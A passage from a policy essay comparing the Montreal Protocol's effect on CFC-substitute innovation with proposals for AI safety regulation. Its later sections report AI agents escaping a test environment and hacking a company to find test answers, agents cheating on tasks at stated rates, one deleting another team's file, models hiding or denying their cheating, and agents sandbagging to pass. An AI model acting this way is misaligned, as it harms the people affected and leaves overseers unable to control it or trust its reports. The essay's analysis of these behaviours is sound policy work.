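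Pielke also wrote that if Parson was right, and firms began work no earlier than 1986 and had viable substitutes within three years, then the problem was "technologically trivial" and could teach little about climate change. But Parson does not say that firms started from nothing in 1986. They already had a list of compounds and some possible ways to make them. Much of the early fall in CFC use also came from changes in aerosols and cleaning that needed no new refrigerant.

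Pielke is right that the speed matters. Producers could move quickly because the replacements were chemically similar to products they already made. This does not undermine Parson's claim that the threat of regulation restarted the research, but it makes the CFC case a weaker guide to problems where nobody has a list of promising candidates.

### Dugoua's test of the patent record

Dugoua tested whether innovation on substitutes rose more after the treaty than it would have without it. She describes her study as the first quantitative test of this question. It covers 14 HCFCs and HFCs, 12 from a December 1988 report on possible CFC substitutes and two from histories of the treaty. Dugoua searched American patents and scientific articles for every known English name of each compound, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

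Patent counts for CFC substitutes rose steeply after 1987, but chemical research in general might have grown at the same time, so Dugoua needed a comparison group. She chose hazardous air pollutants, a legal category that includes benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses many of them in similar ways, but they have nothing to do with the ozone layer. She picked the 28 whose patent counts had followed the trend most similar to that of the substitutes before the treaty.

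The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change for the substitutes and subtracts the change for the comparison group:

effect = (S_after − S_before) − (P_after − P_before)

Here S is the average number of patents a year per substitute, and P is the average per pollutant. If S rose from 5 to 30 while P rose from 5 to 9, the estimated effect would be 21 patents a year per substitute. This estimate is valid only if the two averages would have changed by the same amount without the treaty. Dugoua's full version also adjusts for lasting differences between compounds, yearly changes common to all compounds, and the documents' topics.

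The estimated effect was about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, a rise of almost 400% from the previous average of 5.4. Dugoua puts the rise in articles at 500% in the introduction and 576% in the detailed results.

The first method can count one patent several times, because many patents mention several substitutes. Dugoua therefore also treated all 14 compounds as a single unit and compared them with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match their record up to 1985. Patents still more than doubled by this method, rising by about 135%, and articles rose by about 180%. These lower figures are probably safer to rely on.

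Dugoua also used the patents to test the rumour of a hidden breakthrough. If companies had kept finished inventions secret, the treaty should have made them hurry to file before their competitors did, and patents would have peaked suddenly within months. Monthly counts instead rose gradually, and the difference from the comparison group became statistically significant only in 1989. DuPont and Allied, the two most active firms, filed most of their patents after that year. Of the 566 firms that patented on substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before.

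This is good evidence against a large store of hidden inventions, but it cannot rule out a single important one, which might add only one patent to the count. In the weeks after the signing, DuPont and Allied filed some patents that later inventors cited heavily. Dugoua thinks the two companies probably had a head start on some technologies.

### What the test cannot separate

The biggest difficulty is that the science changed at almost the same time as the rules. Maxwell and Briscoe report that almost immediately after governments signed the treaty, aircraft flights over Antarctica produced strong evidence linking chlorine compounds to the ozone hole. Further confirmation followed in March 1988. Companies might have increased their research because of this evidence even without the treaty. The comparison group cannot be used to separate the two effects, because neither the treaty nor the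 ozone findings had much to do with benzene.

Dugoua tests one version of this objection, that consumers alarmed by the ozone hole pushed companies to innovate. Six of the substitutes had uses that consumers never see, such as industrial chillers and precision cleaning. Patents rose sharply for almost all of these too, so consumer pressure was probably not the main cause. But this does not show whether the scientific findings also led companies to expect stricter laws, with or without the Montreal Protocol.

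The estimates also measure the effect of the whole series of controls, including ratification, national laws and the later agreements in London and Copenhagen, not just the 1987 signing. The choice of compounds may exaggerate the rise too, because most of them come from a list drawn up after the treaty, which would tend to leave out candidates that companies had already abandoned.

Finally, a patent count measures inventive activity, not whether products were ready to use. One of the most cited patents concerned an asthma spray, and a patent on any substitute could come years before a usable product. The results fit Parson's account well, but they support a broader conclusion than "the treaty produced the substitutes": innovation grew after controls and scientific proof arrived together, and industry had not already developed most of it.

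The *Review of Economics and Statistics* published Dugoua's study in 2025, with the same conclusions in its abstract. These figures come from a working paper dated three days before the journal accepted the study in June 2023, so the figures probably changed little in the published version.

### Was the treaty possible because it was cheap?

There is also a theoretical reason to think that substitutes were within easy reach. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett published a model in which each country pays for its own pollution cuts but all countries share the benefits, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Barrett found that a treaty with many members can hold together only when cuts are cheap, but then countries would have made most of them anyway. Economists often cite the Montreal Protocol as an example, partly because a 1987 EPA study found that the benefits to the United States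 far exceeded the costs.

Other writers dispute this reading. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation and rejected the idea that the treaty only formalized what countries would have done on their own. Benedick told the US Senate in 2005 that the treaty had imposed "substantial short-term economic costs", though he was not a neutral witness.

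Dugoua answers that governments in 1987 expected the costs to be low, but companies still had to do the research that would bring them down. Barrett's model treats the cost of cutting pollution as fixed. If each round of cuts instead makes the next one cheaper, a modest treaty can lead to a much stricter one. A full phase-out was too expensive to agree on in 1987 but had become acceptable by 1990.

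This explains the later agreements better than the first one. Governments decide based on expected costs, so a treaty they expected to be cheap is still consistent with Barrett's prediction. It also leaves open why they expected costs to fall when nobody had a qualified CFC substitute for refrigeration.

The political scientist Karen Litfin describes a chicken-and-egg problem in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), which Pielke quotes in Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*. There could be no substitutes without regulation, but in many people's minds, "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation". Maxwell and Briscoe likewise think the case for a phase-out became much stronger once industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years. Even Parson allows that the more hopeful reading of DuPont's message in 1986 helped the negotiations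 "a little".

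## Would AI safety requirements produce safer AI in the same way?

In September 2025 the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI, released *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a podcast episode that presents the Montreal Protocol as a model for AI. The guest was Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who investigated the cause of the ozone hole in Antarctica in the 1980s. She called it an "urban myth" that chemical companies had CFC substitutes ready. One host replied that AI companies also insist there is no other way to build AI, and that they have no incentive to look for one until someone pressures them. Solomon agreed that companies behave like this, and gave the catalytic converter as another example.

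She was more doubtful about AI, though she said she was no expert on it. CFCs did not earn chemical companies much money, so the companies had little reason to keep making them, whereas AI companies see enormous profits in what they are already doing. She also thought it helped to have at least some idea of a practical alternative. She described the original Protocol as a freeze that companies soon went beyond, but the 1987 text already included the 50% cut, so the treaty was stricter than she made it sound.

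Other papers draw different lessons from the ozone treaty. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to put the most advanced AI research under a single international body, cites the world's move to "safer HFC technology", although most uses of CFCs were not replaced by HFCs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists "identifiable alternative technologies" among the conditions that made the treaty work, which is closer to Pielke's view than to Parson's. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the treaty's exit clause, which no country has used.

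Some researchers make the general argument without mentioning ozone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), blames companies for choosing a technology that nobody can confidently say is safe. He imagines an aviation industry that bred ever larger birds instead of building aeroplanes, and lobbied Congress to scrap the safety rules when the birds kept eating passengers. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) argues that binding standards would push companies to innovate. Carvão's *The Dual Imperative* (2024) likewise argues that containing catastrophic risks will take new inventions, and that companies need regulation to give them a reason to develop these.

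Parson now leads a programme on AI at UCLA's law school. None of the AI papers listed on his profile there has ozone in its title, so none seems to be mainly about the comparison.

If the CFC case is a guide, a strict rule is most likely to produce safer AI when:

- plausible safer designs exist but get too little investment
- the rule sets a target that someone can measure
- companies believe that governments will enforce it
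- competitors abroad cannot escape it
- some leading companies expect to gain from it

### Do safer designs exist?

Russell describes several approaches to building safer AI. In an "assistance game", a program has to serve people's interests but starts out uncertain what those are, so it has a reason to defer to people and to let them switch it off. A "formal oracle" only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical argument, so it can only report what follows from the information it starts with. He also wants engineers to build AI from parts they understand, as they do with nuclear power plants, instead of training a huge network and then trying to make it safe.

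Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025 that would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own. The Future of Life Institute uses the term "Tool AI" for any system that people can control with as much assurance as its risk requires. The institute cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a useful narrow system.

None of the general-purpose designs is close to replacing today's chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). In 2024 Russell reported that assistance games worked quite well in the video game Minecraft, but that a replacement for ChatGPT was "still some distance away". In April 2026 the law professor Yonathan Arbel wrote that "we do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI" (*Catalytic Regulation*). In CFC terms, these designs are candidate substitutes at best, and nobody has a workable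 process for producing them.

The proposed safer AI designs are weaker candidates than HFC-134a was. HFC-134a came from a short list of related compounds whose properties chemists could measure and roughly predict, so DuPont could estimate how long the remaining work would take. A similar estimate for an assistance-game chatbot would be little more than a guess.

One reply is that a substitute does not have to resemble what it replaces. Electronics firms replaced CFC-113 with water, terpenes and no-clean soldering. The Future of Life Institute similarly argues that narrow AI tools could deliver almost all the benefits people expect from general systems. That may be true of protein folding or cancer diagnosis, but it is much less obvious for software development or office work, where customers pay for agents because they can handle many kinds of task.

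The other reply is that safer AI could come from better training of existing designs. The British government's AI Security Institute found that a model's tendency to cheat on tests depends substantially on how developers train it, not just on how capable it is, according to The Decoder. This is encouraging for supporters of regulation, because companies can change their training much faster than they can invent a new kind of AI. But better training would make the same systems behave better without providing the guarantees that Russell wants.

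There is better evidence that safety research gets too little investment. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but gave it only 1% to 2%, according to Arbel. A rule could change such decisions, but the CFC case can't show whether the extra research would produce a safer design.

### What would a company have to prove?

The Montreal Protocol limited weighted kilograms of known chemicals, which governments could count. An AI rule needs some equivalent. The Future of Life Institute proposes to sort systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence:

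| Strong in | What a company would need before release |
|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing |
| One | A safety audit by national authorities |
| Two | An approved estimate that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| All three | A mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including that people can control it |

It would also ban any system trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations until governments agreed to lift the limit.

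Deciding what to prove is difficult. Russell concedes that "safe" is too general a property to define, and suggests that governments start with "red lines", meaning behaviour that is clearly unacceptable and easy to recognise. One of his examples is AI breaking into other computer systems, which has already happened. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

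Recognising a violation afterwards is much easier than proving in advance that none will occur. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that regulators would have to foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools that did not exist when they certified the system. It recommends that companies run a safety management system instead. Russell wants the proof in advance, with a built-in detector and an off switch as a backup. Such a proof seems feasible for narrow properties, such as a program never writing to a certain part of memory. It is much harder for his red line against helping terrorists build biological weapons, because nobody has a precise description of everything that would count as help.

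### Would companies believe in the rule, and could they escape it?

American AI companies have received mixed signals about regulation. The Trump administration publicly rejects anything like "an FDA for AI", but in the summer of 2026 it intervened twice to restrict or delay access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). In the states, the strictest bills on advanced AI have failed and more moderate ones have become law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. AI companies therefore have good reason to expect some regulation, but unlike DuPont, which knew which chemicals the rules would cover, they have little reason to redesign their products for a standard that no government has announced.

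Foreign competitors are a bigger problem. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and this worked partly because a few companies made CFCs, which were used in a narrow class of goods that customs officers could identify. When a developer publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can download the model, and customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

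Governments could still control access to their markets. The Future of Life Institute proposes requiring approval in every country where people can use a system. Arbel points out that American tax advantages for energy-efficient products led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign theirs. Russell goes further and proposes computer chips that run only software with a proof of safety. Controlling market access would probably be enough to influence companies that sell to large businesses. It would do little about models that people run privately, and Russell's chips would solve that problem only if they were used nearly everywhere.

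### Who would gain?

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published proposals for outside testing of the most powerful models. According to Axios, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body that industry pays for and the government oversees. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a US-led international forum. Axios notes that these companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, which start-ups would find much harder.

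This looks like DuPont's position in 1986, when its managers could expect to gain from limits on CFCs. But DuPont expected to profit from selling substitutes, which it first had to develop. An AI company could profit from certification because smaller rivals can't afford it, without making its own models any safer. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, so it could give them up and survive. Advanced AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably resist any rule that today's models could not meet.

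Critics of regulation argue that it favors large companies. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* warns that "paperwork favors the powerful", as with drug approvals. Lyons (2025), in *Design Mandate Proposals Threaten American AI Leadership*, argues that rules on how to design AI also make products more alike, leaving companies less to compete on. Lyons is writing about rules against biased AI, but the argument also applies to safety rules that prescribe a method. It applies less to rules that set a result and let companies choose how to reach it, as the Montreal Protocol did.

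### When a strict rule becomes a ban

A rule forces innovation only if companies can meet it within a reasonable time. The leading agents of late 2026 arguably count as strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, so the Future of Life Institute's proposal would require a mathematical proof from their developers. Nobody knows how to write that proof, so the rule would act as a ban until someone worked it out.

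Supporters might accept that, since they think such systems are too dangerous to release without proof. But then the reason for the rule is that it stops something harmful, whether or not it leads to a safer replacement. The Montreal Protocol gave companies more flexibility because it phased in the cuts over a decade and left open which uses of CFCs to give up first.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company creates a general AI system, others adapt it for particular uses, and each decides how much to invest in safety and performance. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the companies adapting the system can make the final product less safe, presumably because the creator leaves the safety work to them. Stronger standards for both can raise safety and performance above the level without any rule, because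 each company can then count on the other to do its share. This result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions about companies' choices, but it is a reason to regulate the developers of general systems directly.

*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes making developers publish small versions of their most advanced models, so that outside researchers could develop safety methods on them and apply these to the large ones. This rule would avoid the problem of unreachable targets because companies already know how to make small models. It would rely on existing technology, and any innovation would come from the researchers who used the small models. The proposal depends on findings from small models holding for much larger ones.

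### What current laws require

Three American states have passed laws on advanced AI, and none of them is technology-forcing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). From January 2027, New York's law will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

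A company can do all of this with the AI it already has. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls the three laws transparency legislation. Anthropic supported them because it thought in 2023 and 2024 that nobody knew enough about the risks to write good technical rules, and that disclosure would provide the evidence for stricter ones later. The Vienna Convention had a similar role for ozone, though binding limits followed only after scientists discovered the ozone hole.

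Amodei thinks disclosure is no longer enough. He wants independent experts to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block models that pose unacceptable risks. Whether this would force new technology depends on where the government set the threshold for unacceptable risk. If the leading companies' current models passed, the rule would only hold back the companies behind them.

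### Rewards instead of mandates

Arbel argues that governments should pay for safety before they try to require it. American politicians have little interest in mandates, and he thinks nobody yet knows enough to write good ones. He points out that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more generally capable, so a company can present gains in capability as progress on safety.

Arbel's main proposal is a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing drugs for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed what they spent it on, and regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. Arbel also suggests a tax reduction of perhaps 10% for customers who choose certified AI, preference in government contracts, and a presidential medal for safety research. To encourage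 sharing, he would let companies patent safety methods but require them to license those methods to competitors at modest rates.

One objection is that companies would relabel ordinary research as safety research. Arbel replies that audits would help, and that companies already spend so much on making AI more capable that a modest subsidy would not be worth an elaborate fraud. The second point is not very convincing, because relabelling a project takes little effort. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a new drug has to pass clinical trials, whereas Arbel himself says that AI has no settled safety test.

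The CFC case gives some support to both rewards and mandates. A subsidy might have kept DuPont's research going when the threat of regulation faded, but customers would still have had no reason to buy substitutes that cost more than CFCs. Arbel's credit for customers would help only if it covered the difference in price or quality. He doesn't present rewards as a permanent alternative to mandates, and he expects what companies learn to improve later rules. Given how little anyone knows about safer designs, starting with rewards seems sensible, though it assumes there is time for both.

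### An illustration: a 1% limit on cheating

A hypothetical rule shows how these problems are connected. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that each agent attempts every version five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Suppose a government banned the sale of any agent that cheated in more than 1% of runs. The rates below come from Gray Swan and InternetUA.

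| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Reduction needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | 98% |

This limit would be technology-following for OpenAI, which already sells a model that passes. The other three would have to change their models, but they would know that a low rate is possible. The limit would be technology-forcing for them only if they couldn't find or license OpenAI's methods. A limit of 0.1% would force all four to develop something new.

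OpenAI would gain most from the 1% limit, so it would have good reason to support that limit and oppose a stricter one. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst on the test, so their developers would lose access to the market or have to retrain them. Users could also retrain an open-weight model after it passed.

The result would depend heavily on which test was used. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% (The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). These are older models, so the figures are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's, but both models would have failed by a wide margin.

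When the limit is this low, chance also affects which models pass. A 1% limit allows four cases of cheating in 475 independent runs. A model with a true cheating rate of 0.8% would fail about one time in three, while a model with a true rate of 1.5% would pass about one time in six. Regulators would need several thousand runs to tell the two apart reliably.

Companies could also pass without making their agents more honest. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but developers could train on similar ones. They could make an agent give up whenever a task became difficult, which would reduce cheating but also make the agent less useful. Their training could also teach the agent to hide its cheating, which is a concern because most of the models in the British tests did not admit to cheating when asked. A government could make it harder to pass in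 these ways by changing the scenarios often, requiring agents to complete a minimum share of the tasks, and checking samples of their work for real customers.
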